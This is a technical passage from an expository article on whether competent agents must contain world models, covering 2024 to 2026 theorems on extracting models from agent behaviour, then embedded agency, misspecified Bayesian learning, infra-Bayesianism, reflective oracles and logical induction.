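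So the experiment is good evidence that the extraction method works even on agents that fail badly at some goals, at least in a small environment, but it is not evidence that an agent trained without an explicit model will develop an implicit one. The 2025 paper relies on its theorem for that claim. Experiments on the internals of trained networks test that claim most directly.

### What "contain" means

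Richens and colleagues have described their conclusion in several ways. Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) wrote in the conference version of their paper, *General agents need world models*, that general agents "are world models". Richens, Abel and colleagues shortened this to "Agents = World models" on their conference poster and added "No model-free path to AGI". The later version of the paper has "contain" instead of "need" in its title.

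Suppose an engineer who knows how the sticking door behaves gives the robot a lookup table with eleven rows, one for each value of *k* from 0 to 10. The action is "wait" in the first three rows and "push" in the rest. The robot makes the best choice for each goal, and an observer can work out from its choices that *P* is between 0.26 and 0.355. But no part of the robot stores the number 0.3 or predicts what a push will do. The table contains a model only in the sense that its rows together determine one.

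*Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* makes this objection to the 2024 paper and calls the term "world model" in the paper's title misleading. The post takes the term to mean that an agent's thinking uses a distinct part that represents the world. That is a claim about the agent's structure, while the theorem is only about behaviour. The post compares the theorem to von Neumann and Morgenstern's coherence theorem, which doesn't establish that an agent stores a utility function. It still regards the result as a real advance, and suggests calling what the theorem recovers an implicit behavioural model. Levine likewise says that the 2024 theorem leaves open whether and how the agent represents the model.

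Richens and colleagues largely accept this. They write that their theorem proves only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it or uses it in any other particular way, and they make no deeper claims about what the agent knows. Similarly, "no model-free path" means that if model-free training produces a sufficiently general agent, that agent's policy will determine an accurate model, not that such training will fail. They argue that this result removes a major reason for preferring model-free training, since it can't avoid the difficulty of learning how the world works. Their argument doesn't settle whether it is easier to learn an explicit model or to let an implicit one develop.

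They go further and argue that because a network's policy is a function of its activations, the activations must encode a world model. This is too strong if it refers to the activations at a single moment. When the robot considers the bet with *k* = 3, its activations need to carry only the decision to push. The observer forms the estimate by comparing decisions about many different goals, so the information could be spread across the network's weights without ever appearing in the activations all at once.

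### Why competence does the work

The 2025 paper contrasts its theorem with representation theorems, such as one by the statistician Leonard Savage. Savage showed that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms of rationality, an observer can assign it beliefs and a utility function that explain all its choices, though the beliefs needn't be true. Richens and colleagues point out that an observer may even be able to fit a model and a utility function to an agent that acts at random, which doesn't show that acting at random requires a world model. Their theorem assumes success in the real environment rather than rationality, so it recovers the real transition function. If an observer assumes only that the agent does well according to its own model, the same method recovers that model, accurate or not. But this version already assumes that the agent has one.

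A sceptic could object that assuming the agent succeeds already assumes most of the conclusion. A robot that can always tell whether more than three of ten pushes are likely to succeed has, in effect, answered a question about *P*, and the theorem assumes that the agent gets such questions right for every state, action and result. A partial reply is that the proof needs only a small selection of goals, one for each value of *k* for each transition, and Richens and colleagues expect that many other selections would work. Still, half of the alternatives in these bets are met only if the agent's own action mostly fails. A robot could be excellent at opening doors and at most other things people want from it without handling such goals well.

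The same assumption limits the method's use for safety. Richens and colleagues hope people can extract a world model from a capable agent and use it to check the agent's plans. However, the method returns an estimate for any policy, competent or not. A robot that always waited until *k* reached 8 would yield an estimate of 0.8 for the sticking door. To trust the estimate, the observer needs some assurance that δ is low. They could get it by measuring how often the agent succeeds, since an agent that achieves a goal 60% of the time has a δ of at most 0.4 for that goal. But an observer who runs enough trials to measure this could estimate the door's probability directly by counting how often it opens.

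Extraction can also miss things the agent knows. An agent with an excellent model but a poor planner would fail at many goals, so its choices would reveal little about the model. Richens and colleagues note that a probe of its activations might still find the model. They also leave open what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables, such as whether a door is locked, to be equally competent when it can't observe the whole state.

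## How much of the world an agent must model

The 2025 theorem by Richens and colleagues applies to agents that see the whole state, never choose at random, and do reasonably well at every goal up to some depth. Few real agents fit this description. In 2026 several researchers weakened these assumptions or asked how much a less general agent must know. Their answers range from a few dozen bits to nearly the whole transition function, depending on what the agent must be good at.

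### An agent with a single goal

Harwood and colleagues study an agent whose only goal is to collect as much reward as it can, where the reward depends on which states it visits. The environment has *n* states and *m* actions. The agent sees the state and has one fixed action for each. An observer starts out knowing nothing about the environment, so every possible transition function is equally likely, and then learns which policy is optimal. Harwood and colleagues proved that the observer gains exactly

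$$n\log_2 m\ \text{bits}$$

of information about the environment. For 20 states and 5 actions, the size of the environment in the experiment by Richens and colleagues, that is about 46 bits. A transition function of that size has 100 combinations of state and action. Each has 19 free probabilities, since the twentieth follows from the others, which makes 1,900 numbers in total. The policy therefore carries about one bit for every 41 of them.

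The proof relies on a symmetry between actions. Suppose a door is either open or shut, the robot can push or pull, and it earns a reward whenever the door is open. The observer doesn't know the chance that a push will open the shut door or the chance that a pull will. Each possible pair of chances is a point in a square. Pushing is better on one side of the diagonal and pulling is better on the other. Swapping the two actions reflects the square across the diagonal, so the two halves have equal areas. Learning that pushing is better therefore gives the observer one bit. It raises the observer's best estimate of the chance that a push works from 1/2 to 2/3 and lowers the estimate for a pull to 1/3. The robot's choice when the door is open supplies another bit.

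The general argument is the same. For any two policies, swapping the transition probabilities of their two actions in every state where they differ turns an environment in which one policy is optimal into one in which the other is. Swapping doesn't change volumes, and environments where policies tie for optimal take up no volume, so each of the *m*<sup>*n*</sup> policies is optimal in 1/*m*<sup>*n*</sup> of the possible environments. Learning the optimal policy therefore narrows the possibilities to that fraction, for any reward function that gives some states more reward than others.

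Writing down such a policy also takes *n* log<sub>2</sub> *m* bits, so no policy of this kind could carry more. The result holds only if the observer has no prior idea which actions tend to work. Someone who already knows that keys open most doors learns less from watching a robot use a key. If one action is best in every possible environment, as for Thobani's golfer, the optimal policy carries no information about the environment.

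A policy for a different reward function can add at most 46 bits, so an agent would have to be optimal for at least 41 reward functions to give an observer even one bit for each of the 1,900 numbers. Harwood and colleagues leave open how much information a policy carries if it is only nearly optimal, uses memory, selects actions at random or has access to only part of the state.

### Agents that choose at random or cannot see the state

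Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the 2025 theorem to agents that choose at random. The observer offers the same bets on how many of *n* trials will succeed, and looks at the probability with which the agent takes each first action. If the failure rate δ is below 0.5, the error is at most

$$\left|\hat P-P\right|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)L}{n}}+\frac{2L}{3n}+\frac1n,\qquad L=\ln\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}.$$

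For the sticking door, where each push works with probability 0.3, fifty trials and δ = 0.2 give a bound of 0.12. The bound for a robot that never chooses at random is 0.07.

δ must be below 0.5 because a robot can reach 0.5 by tossing a coin on every bet. Such a robot picks the better alternative half the time, so it succeeds at least half as often as the best policy, even though its choices contain no information about the world. In the 2025 theorem, even a robot with δ = 0.9 could reveal an accurate model, but only because it had to commit to one side of each bet.

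Cifuentes also proved that the same bound holds for an agent that can't see the state, even if every state looks the same to it. The bets explain why. Suppose the robot at the sticking door is blind and can't tell whether a push has worked. It must still choose between betting that at most three of ten pushes succeed and betting that more than three do. To choose well for every possible threshold, it has to know roughly how often pushes work. After choosing, it needs no more information, since it can act at random until it happens to have made ten pushes.

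The robot can achieve such a goal without finding out that it has. As Cifuentes points out, this is possible because the goals refer to true states and have no time limit. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, a blind agent could be optimal while knowing nothing about the door. A penalty for delay might also make the theorem false. So the result doesn't establish what an agent must learn through its sensors.

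Another of Cifuentes's results partly answers the objection that the 2025 theorem requires agents to be competent at too many strange goals. The bets in the original proof list every order in which successes and failures could occur. Cifuentes needs only goals with two alternatives, such as fifty failures in a row or *r* successes in a row. The bets in the experiment by Richens and colleagues also have two alternatives. For an agent that doesn't choose at random and has δ below 0.5, the error shrinks in proportion to (log *n*)/*n*, which is faster than the 1/√*n* of the 2025 bound.

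However, these simpler goals are almost impossible to achieve. At the sticking door, the chance of fifty failures in a row is about 1 in 55 million, compared with 1 in 21 million for fourteen successes in a row and 1 in 70 million for fifteen. An optimal robot therefore aims for successes when *r* is 14 and for failures when *r* is 15, and the observer can conclude that *P* is between 0.29 and 0.30. But nobody could check by experiment that the robot had chosen correctly, and it is hard to see how ordinary training would teach it to choose correctly.

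### Doing well on average

An agent that does well at most goals can still have a high worst-case failure rate if it does terribly at a few. Nayebi therefore assumes only a low average failure rate over the bets, and also allows random choices.

The argument starts from a single bet. Let *w* be the probability that the agent picks the worse alternative, and let μ be the amount by which the better alternative's chance exceeds one half. If exactly one of the two alternatives must come true, the agent's failure rate on this bet is

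$$\delta=w\cdot\frac{4\mu}{1+2\mu}.$$

At the sticking door, "at most three of ten" has a 0.65 chance of being true. A robot that picks the wrong side of that bet 20% of the time has a failure rate of 0.09. "More than one of ten" has a 0.85 chance of being true, and picking the wrong side equally often gives a failure rate of 0.16. An agent with a low failure rate can therefore make only a few mistakes on lopsided bets, but it can choose almost freely when a bet is close to even.

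To estimate *P*, the observer adds up the probabilities with which the agent bets on "more than *k*", for every *k* from 0 to *n*, then subtracts one half and divides by *n*. With one convenient choice of constants, Nayebi's bound on the average error over all transitions is

$$\text{average error}\le\frac{1.73}{\sqrt n}+1.5\,\bar\delta+O\!\left(\frac1n\right),$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the average failure rate and the last term shrinks like 1/*n*.

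This assumption is more realistic, but a low average can hide large errors. With 20 states and 5 actions, an agent can have an average failure rate of 0.02 and still be completely wrong about what happens in 20 of the 100 combinations of state and action. Suppose that in one of these combinations the action always leads to one state and the agent expects another. The agent will lose the bets about those two states but win the bets about the other 18, because it correctly expects them never to follow. Most possible transitions never happen, and predicting this correctly keeps the agent's average failure rate low.

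The observer recovers knowledge of interventions, which is what a transition function describes. The transition function doesn't generally determine counterfactuals, so the observer can't recover those even if the agent never loses a bet. The exception is an environment without chance, where the state and the action determine the next state. In that case, the transition function also determines what would have followed from a different action.

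### What an agent must remember

Nayebi's results for hidden states address the question that Cifuentes's blind robot leaves open. The agent now bets on tests like those in a predictive state representation, such as "push, and it opens". After the agent announces its bet, someone carries out the test's actions.

A yes-or-no bet reveals only whether the agent considers the outcome more likely than not. The robot at the locked door should bet against "push, and it opens" whether its probability for that outcome is 0.37 or 0.13. Nayebi proved that even an optimal agent's answers to all such bets don't in general determine its predictions. The observer can instead let the agent choose between betting on the test and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. As the observer varies that chance, the point where the agent switches from one to the other reveals its prediction. With *K* evenly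 spaced lotteries, the average squared error is at most 2$\bar\delta$ + 1/(4*K*<sup>2</sup>). For ten lotteries and an agent that never chooses wrongly, the typical error is at most 0.05.

These bets also require memory. If the robot at the locked door has had the readings "unlocked, unlocked, locked", the chance that a push will work is 0.90. After "locked, locked, locked", it is 0.04. Both histories end in the same reading, so a robot that remembers only the latest one must bet the same way after each, and its failure rate, averaged over the two histories, is at least 0.45. More generally, Nayebi proved that an agent with a low enough failure rate can't have the same memory after two histories that justify opposite, confident bets.

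Wentworth's repaired regulator theorem also implies that an agent must store something like a belief state, but it requires exact optimality and the smallest possible memory. Nayebi's theorem requires neither, but it establishes only which histories the memory must distinguish, and the memory may distinguish many others. Like the 2025 theorem, Nayebi's applies only to agents that do well on the bets.

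Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, reach a similar conclusion from ordinary tasks. Their agent knows its goal and sees the current state, but nobody tells it which of several environments it is in. For example, two buildings might have identical-looking doors that open by pushing in one building and by pulling in the other. Yamin and colleagues proved that if every good policy must pass through such a door, a policy that is close enough to optimal in both buildings must arrive there with different memories in each. If the agent always reaches the door and, ignoring discounting, loses at most 10% of the difference in value between the right and wrong action, an observer could identify the building correctly from the agent's memory at least 90% of the time.

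The theorem compares the agent with one that already knows the building. No agent can come that close to optimal unless it can find out where it is before it reaches the door. Yamin and colleagues' test environment, ForkWorld, illustrates this. A corridor leads to a fork, the goal is at the end of the upper or lower arm, and in some episodes the up and down controls are swapped. Nothing in the corridor reveals whether they are. When the agents first reached the fork, a probe of their internal state did no better than chance at identifying whether the controls were swapped. After they had tried one arm and come back, the probe was 97% to 100% accurate for the agents with memory, and still at chance for the agent without memory. The agents with memory reached the goal in 75% to 88% of episodes. The agent without memory reached it in 19%, less than the 50% it would have scored by always picking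 the same arm, because it often failed to commit to either.

Yamin and colleagues also proved that someone could decode the local transition probabilities from an agent's memory if the memory contains enough information to predict the values of suitable one-step goals. This condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, since the values of those goals are predictions about the next state.

### Models of part of the environment

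A robot arm that stacks blocks has little need to predict what happens when it grasps at empty air. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) prove a version of the 2025 theorem that leaves such predictions out. Their agent chooses between options, which are skills that may take many steps, such as picking up a red block. A state affords an option if carrying it out there has roughly the intended result. They show that a competent agent's policy determines a partial world model, which covers only the options that each state affords.

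Competence here means that on a randomly chosen task of depth up to *n*, the agent's chance of success is within ζ of the best possible, except with some small probability *q*. The agent doesn't choose at random, and it can get from any state to any other. Then for every ε above 0,

$$\Pr\!\left(|\hat P-P|\ge\phi+\varepsilon\right)\le\frac{\rho^{\,n\varepsilon}}{1-\rho},\qquad \phi=\tfrac12\sqrt{\frac{1+\zeta}{n(1-\zeta)}},\qquad \rho=2\sqrt{q(1-q)}.$$

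For *n* = 100 and ζ = *q* = 0.1, φ is about 0.055, and the chance of an error above 0.155 is at most 1.5%. The bound assumes that the agent's failures on different tasks are independent. That is doubtful, because failures are concentrated where the agent's model is wrong. For example, a robot that misjudges one door will tend to fail at every task involving that door. The theorem also leaves out what happens when a skill fails, which is often what someone worried about accidents wants to know.

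Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, assess an agent's model one transition at a time. They point out that success at a long task often depends on a few bottlenecks, such as logging in to a website, and that an agent can do well while being wrong about much else. Their bets offer a choice between exactly *r* and exactly *r* + 1 successes in *n* trials. If the agent's failure rate on the bets for one transition is at most δ, and δ is below 0.5, the error for that transition is at most

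$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)}+\frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P(1-P).$$

For the sticking door with fifty trials and δ = 0.01, the new bound is 0.012, compared with 0.065 from the 2025 theorem. For δ = 0.2 it is 0.086, slightly worse than the 2025 theorem's 0.072. More trials would barely help, because the second part of the formula doesn't depend on *n*. The new bound therefore improves on the old one only for transitions that the agent handles very well.

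To find those transitions, the method uses the agent's choices to calculate a range that should contain *P* if δ is as low as claimed. It certifies the transition if the true *P* lies in that range. The method therefore needs the number that the agent's choices are supposed to reveal. Lu and colleagues reply that the true probability is used only for certification, not to make the estimate, and that a simulator or recorded data can often supply that probability. That is reasonable for auditing which parts of a known environment an agent understands, but it doesn't help an observer who hopes to learn about an unfamiliar environment from the agent.

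Lu and colleagues also prove that some outside check is necessary, because behaviour alone can't show which environment an agent is in. If an agent does badly in the real environment, an observer can construct a false environment in which the same behaviour would count as competent.

In a maze with 625 cells, their agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both were at certified transitions, but it often got stuck when the task involved objects at uncertified ones. As in the experiment by Richens and colleagues, the agent planned with an explicit model, so the test shows only that certification can locate the accurate parts of that model.

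### Competence at every depth

Lu and colleagues motivate their approach with an impossibility result. If a deterministic, memoryless policy is not optimal, then for every failure rate δ below 1 there is a goal on which it does worse than δ allows. Their argument is that small shortfalls compound when a task is repeated. If the agent falls 1% short of the best possible success rate on some goal, its success rate on a goal that requires the same thing 69 times in a row is less than half of the best possible.

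This doesn't contradict the 2025 theorem, which assumes a failure rate only for goals up to a fixed depth. It also concerns agents that the theorem excludes. A deterministic, memoryless policy always takes the same action in the same state while it pursues a given goal. If the goal is to wait at the shut door and then push it, a robot with such a policy either waits forever or pushes immediately. It always fails at this goal, which has a depth of two, while a robot with memory can always succeed. The theorem allows policies that use memory, and its bets require it.

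The repetition argument does show a practical limit, because small errors also accumulate for agents with memory. Suppose a robot loses 1% of the best possible success rate with each sub-goal. For the sticking door, the 2025 error bound is tightest at a depth of about 100, where it is 0.11. At a depth of 500, the robot succeeds less than 1% as often as the best policy, and the bound grows to 0.36. The 2025 theorem's guarantee for poor agents on very long goals will therefore rarely apply.

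### How many questions an observer must ask

Most of these methods assume that the observer knows the agent's exact choice, or the exact probability of each choice. In practice, an observer sees only one action per query. In an open problem about the 2024 causal theorem, Levine asks how many such queries an observer needs to recover the causal graph and its probabilities to a given accuracy, and how that number depends on δ. Levine suggests starting with environments with only two variables, because a researcher can calculate exactly which models fit the agent's behaviour.

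The switching points make this hard because two actions are almost equally good there, so a nearly optimal agent can choose between them more or less at random. An observer needs about 2,400 samples to tell an agent that picks treatment A 52% of the time from one that picks it 50% of the time.

Nayebi's estimate is more robust because it sums choices over many bets. With 100 trials there are 101 bets, and sampling one choice for each adds a standard error of at most about 0.05. But covering all 2,000 transitions in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions takes about 200,000 queries. Applying the causal theorem also requires determining which variables affect which, and a weak effect can be hard to distinguish from none.

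### What sets the required accuracy

To pursue each goal, an agent must answer a question about its environment, and its model has to be accurate enough to answer that question. With one set of payoffs, the robot at the door needs to know only whether the chance that the door is locked is above 0.4. If the key is sometimes nearby, the robot also needs to know whether that chance is above 0.1. A wider range of goals adds more thresholds, so the robot must know the probability more precisely.

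Deeper goals make small errors matter more. Suppose a route goes through twenty doors that each open with probability 0.97, but the robot believes the probability is 0.99. It expects to get through all twenty 82% of the time, but the true figure is 54%, so it will wrongly choose this route over a detour that works 70% of the time. If the detour worked only 40% of the time, the same error would not change its choice.

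The required accuracy also depends on which transitions matter for success. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a drawer. A model that only has to predict whether the drawer will open can leave out its texture but must allow for a latch. A model that has to answer new visual questions may need much more detail. Similarly, a robot can be excellent at getting through doors without a model of which pushes set off an alarm, but it needs one if the task is to get through quietly.

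## Agents that are part of the world they model

So far, the robot's model has covered the door's lock, the sensor and the key, but not the robot itself, including its battery and the processor that computes whether to push. Most of the frameworks and theorems above also place the agent outside the environment it models, sending actions in and receiving observations back. Some rely heavily on this separation; the 2025 theorem by Richens and colleagues, for example, excludes agents that can break themselves.

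*Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, contrasts two kinds of agent. Alexei, a dualistic agent, is playing a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can fit a model of the whole game in his head. Emmy, an embedded agent, lives in the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same kind of parts, so it can damage or alter her.

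*Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a game that a dualistic framework can't represent. An agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one, or it can do a very long calculation to crack the box open and take them all. A thermometer in the box destroys the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat. In such a framework, the reward depends on which actions the agent takes, not on how it computed them. Two agents that both crack the box must therefore get the same reward, even if one of them gave off enough heat to destroy the prizes.

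An engineer could patch this by making "think for another second" an action and letting the agent learn how much it raises the temperature. But deciding whether to think for another second also takes computation, which produces more heat. That extra heat may be negligible in practice, but the model always leaves out some of the agent's computation.

### A model that fits inside the world

An exact model of the world would have to include the agent, and therefore the model itself. A program can contain a complete copy of its own source code, so storing such a model is less of an obstacle than running it. A robot that simulated the building it was in in full detail would have to simulate itself running the simulation, so it could never finish ahead of the events it was trying to predict.

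Soares explains that limiting Solomonoff induction, the predictive half of AIXI, to short, fast programs makes it computable but leaves it unable to model a world that contains it. Suppose the predictor considers only programs shorter than 20 bits that take at most 1,000 steps per observation. There are about a million of these, so running them all could take a billion steps. Any program that models a world containing the predictor would have to carry out those steps too, exceeding the limit of 1,000, so the predictor gives zero probability to its own existence. Raising the limit doesn't help, because the predictor's own running time rises with it.

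The usual answer is to model the world coarsely. The robot treats the door as locked or unlocked and ignores the positions of the door's atoms. The result by Harwood and colleagues suggests that a very coarse model can be enough for an agent with a single goal.

An agent that is part of the world it models may need several models at different levels of detail, and these can disagree. A simple model may predict that a key will work, while a more detailed one that includes rust predicts that it will jam. According to *Embedded Agency*, standard probability theory does not explain well when to switch to the more detailed model or how to translate between the two.

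### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

A coarse model is never exactly true, so all of an embedded agent's hypotheses may be false. In that case, realizability fails, and Bayesian learning loses many of its guarantees.

Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent considers only two possibilities, that it lands heads with probability 0.2 or with probability 0.8. The agent starts with even odds. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each tail divides them by 4. After *H* heads and *T* tails, the odds are

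$$4^{H-T}.$$

The lead, *H* − *T*, is a random walk. After 100 flips its standard deviation is 10. A lead of 10 takes only 55 heads and gives odds of about a million to one. The chance of odds at least that extreme, in either direction, is 37%, and the chance that the agent will be more than 99% sure of a false hypothesis is 76%. If the flips continue forever, the odds will keep returning to even and reversing.

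This matters when the agent has to act. While it favours 0.8, it will pay up to 0.80 for a ticket that pays 1 if the next flip is heads, although the ticket's expected value is only 0.50. The swings happen because the two hypotheses are equally far from the truth. If the agent considered 0.4 and 0.8 instead, it would settle on 0.4, which is closer to the truth, and become just as certain of a false hypothesis.

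One guarantee survives, as MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, an online version of part of *Embedded Agency*, points out. If we again measure surprise by the negative logarithm of probability, now in bits, a Bayesian agent's total surprise never exceeds that of a hypothesis *h* on its list by more than

$$\log_2\frac{1}{\pi(h)},$$

where π(*h*) is the starting probability of *h*. For the coin, this is one bit in total, however many flips there are. But each hypothesis averages 1.32 bits of surprise per flip, while someone who knew that the coin was fair would average 1 bit. The agent does almost as well as the better of two bad forecasters.

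AIXI has a similar guarantee relative to every computable predictor, so it can predict well even if no program matches the world exactly. But good predictions don't ensure good actions, and the existing proofs that AIXI or its variants act well assume realizability.

For this coin, the agent could consider every bias from 0 to 1. An embedded agent can't do the same for its whole environment, because it can't store a list of everything the environment might do.

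### Planning for the worst case

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which a hypothesis can leave some things open. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent judges a policy by its worst expected result under any distribution in the set. For the coin, one hypothesis could be that the chance of heads on each flip is between 0.2 and 0.8. This is true of a fair coin, so the agent can have a true hypothesis without specifying the exact chance of heads.

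In the worst case, the ticket on heads is worth 0.2, so the agent won't pay 0.7 for it. It also turns down a ticket that costs 0.4, even though buying it would earn 0.1 per flip on average. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) studies agents of this kind that choose repeatedly and must learn which hypothesis is true. It measures regret against the result that the true hypothesis guarantees, which is easier to match than the result of the best action in the actual environment. By that measure, an agent that always refuses the ticket has no regret.

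The theory also needs a rule for learning. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, attach a scale λ and an offset *b* to each distribution μ in the set. A policy whose return is *f* then has the value

$$\min_{(\lambda\mu,\,b)}\left(\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f]+b\right).$$

λ starts at 1 and *b* at 0. After an observation, λ becomes the observation's probability under μ, and *b* becomes the expected return from the possibilities that the observation ruled out.

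The offset stops the agent from abandoning its own plans. Suppose a robot is in building A or building B and has no basis for giving either a probability. A coin toss sends it to the front door or the back door. At the front door it has no choice to make, and it gets 10 in building A and 0 in building B. At the back door, pushing is worth 0 in A and 8 in B, while using the key is worth 4 in both. Before the toss, the two plans have these average values:

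| Plan for the back door | Building A | Building B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Use the key | 7 | 2 | 2 |

Pushing is the better plan. But if the robot reached the back door and forgot about the front one, it would use the key, because pushing might then get it nothing. The infra-Bayesian robot keeps an offset of 5 for building A, so it compares the same numbers as before and pushes. Its choice therefore depends on what it would have received at a door it never reached, which some people will find hard to accept.

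Aryal and colleagues built a first working agent on these principles. In a test with uncertainty of this kind, its worst-case regret was lower than that of classical learning agents. It also made the most profitable choice in Newcomb's problem, in which a sealed box contains a million dollars only if a predictor expected the agent not to take a second box containing a thousand dollars. The agent can't yet handle problems with states, such as planning a route through two doors.

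### Predictions that change what they predict

An agent that is part of the world it models sometimes cannot have an accurate model, however much memory it has, because the model can change what it describes. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of someone mapping a road that is still under construction. If the builders read whatever map is drawn and deliberately build the road somewhere else, no map can be accurate.

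An agent that predicts its own behaviour can be in the same position. Suppose a robot asks whether it is more likely to push or to fetch the key, and then does the opposite. No fixed answer can be right, because the robot always fetches the key if the answer is always "push" and always pushes if the answer is always "fetch". The only consistent probability of pushing is one half, and the answer has to be random. If the robot could read the exact number 0.5 and followed a fixed rule for that case, such as "push", the prediction would be wrong again.

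A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, at random where it needs to. An agent asks it whether a program will take a certain action with probability above a threshold *p*, and the program may itself consult the oracle. If the true probability is *q*, the oracle answers yes when *p* is below *q* and no when *p* is above *q*. When they are equal, the answer can be random. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a program like the contrary robot. At a threshold of one half, the oracle must answer yes exactly half the time. An agent can find *q* as precisely as it likes by trying different thresholds, but it can never confirm the exact value, so it can't systematically contradict that value.

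Other agents create a similar problem. Suppose two players each have a list of strategies the other might be using. The first player's best strategy, given its list, may be missing from the second player's list. Adding it changes the second player's beliefs and therefore its best strategy, which may now be missing from the first player's list. The grain of truth problem, which Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed in 1993, is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. Small classes are easy to find. For example, in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the players might consider only strategies that cooperate until a fixed round or until somebody defects. The best response to any beliefs about those strategies is another one of them.

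Wyeth and colleagues proved that the strategies a program can compute with a reflective oracle form a much larger class of this kind, which includes every computable strategy. One of the earlier theorems that seemed to rule this out doesn't apply, because it assumes that every random strategy in the class has a deterministic counterpart that always chooses actions the random one is reasonably likely to take. With a reflective oracle, some random strategies have no such counterpart.

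In a repeated game with known payoffs, Bayesian players with beliefs over this class eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Players can also reach an approximate equilibrium without knowing the game, or even that other players exist, if they use Thompson sampling. Each player picks an environment at random according to their beliefs, acts for a while as if it were the real one, and then picks again.

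All the players must share the same oracle, an assumption that Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify for people. An ordinary program can approximate a suitable oracle with guesses that eventually settle on the right answers, but in general nobody can tell when the guesses have settled. The results therefore show that players can hold consistent beliefs about each other, but don't give players with limited computing time a practical way to find those beliefs.

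### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* develops a version of AIXI that is part of its own model. Each of its hypotheses describes a whole universe that includes the agent, so the agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations. To choose what to do, it considers each possible action and predicts what would happen if it learned that it had taken that action.

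Such an agent treats its own choices as evidence about what other agents will do. If it takes 1,000 bits to describe one robot, it takes only slightly more to describe a universe with two identical robots, but about 2,000 to describe one with two unrelated robots. Like AIXI, the agent gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions, so it starts out favouring those in which other agents resemble it. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself, the agent cooperates because its own cooperation is evidence that the copy will cooperate too. Under causal decision theory, this reasoning fails because neither agent's choice affects the other's.

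Treating actions as evidence can also trap an agent. *Embedded Agency* describes one that always takes the left-hand path. It believes it would take the right-hand path only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, in which case much else would go wrong too. The right-hand path therefore looks dangerous, so the agent never tries it and never learns otherwise, like the AIXI agent that never pushes a door. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that for any deterministic policy, some set of beliefs makes that policy look optimal in this way.

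Forcing the agent to explore can correct such beliefs, but random exploration can also wreck the agent. A guarantee that the agent will eventually act optimally doesn't rule this out, because every policy is optimal for an agent that can no longer affect anything. How to explore both safely and thoroughly remains an open problem.

An agent that reasons by proof can make a similar mistake. Suppose it can take a $5 note or a $10 note. It first searches for a proof of the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". It takes the $5 if it finds a proof and the $10 otherwise. If the statement is provable, the agent will take the $5, so the claim about the $10 is true because its condition never holds. The agent can therefore prove that the statement is true if it is provable. By Löb's theorem, which also explains why two FairBots cooperate, it follows that the statement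 is provable. Given enough time to search, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Limited planning causes a different problem. Some self-predicting agents plan a fixed number of steps ahead and rely on predictions of their own behaviour after that. Researchers had conjectured that the simplest of these, Self-AIXI, would learn to act optimally under reasonable conditions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* disproves this with a counterexample that works for any fixed number of steps, even though the agent's hypotheses include the true universe. Agents that plan further ahead over time do get arbitrarily close to the best choice given their beliefs.

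### Not knowing what follows from a model

An agent can have a true model and still not know what the model predicts. A robot may know exactly how a combination lock checks a code but need thousands of years to work out which code opens it. MIRI notes that an agent smaller than the world could know the true laws of physics and the world's starting state, but still be able to work out only very roughly what follows from them.

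Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from facts an agent already knows, and standard probability theory doesn't allow for it. Suppose a rule sets a lock's code, and the rule implies that the code is 4071. A perfect Bayesian who knows the rule is already certain of the code.

An agent that gives mathematical statements initial probabilities and updates them by Bayes' rule whenever someone proves a new theorem fails for much the same reason as the agent with the coin. No computable set of probabilities is consistent with everything that follows from a rich enough theory, so none of the agent's hypotheses is right and its beliefs can swing back and forth forever.

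Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a weaker standard in *Logical Induction* (2016). It treats the probability of a statement as the price of a share that pays 1 if the statement is true. Prices meet the standard if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

Suppose an agent has to price many statements of the form "this digit of π is a 7", about digits nobody has computed yet. If it always sets the price at 0.15 and one in ten of the statements is true, a trader who sells a share in each will make an average profit of 0.05 per share. To prevent unlimited profits, the agent has to move its prices towards 0.10, unless there is a quick way to predict the digits more accurately. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) presents a theorem that some computable pricing method prevents unlimited profits,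 whatever process supplies the proofs. Levine suggests using such prices to estimate, before a proof is available, whether an unfamiliar program will cooperate.

The logical induction standard rules out only unlimited profits, so prices can be badly wrong for any finite number of statements, including the one the agent needs today. Logical induction also lacks a rule for choosing actions.

### What learned models avoid

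None of these answers solves all the problems. Reflective oracles handle self-reference but assume unlimited computing power. Logical induction works within limits on computing power but covers only beliefs. Infra-Bayesianism covers both beliefs and actions, but its working agents are tiny. Soares also asked three basic questions that a complete theory would have to answer: which possible worlds count as containing a given program, how to score the program's success if the world can alter it, and how much weight to give each world.

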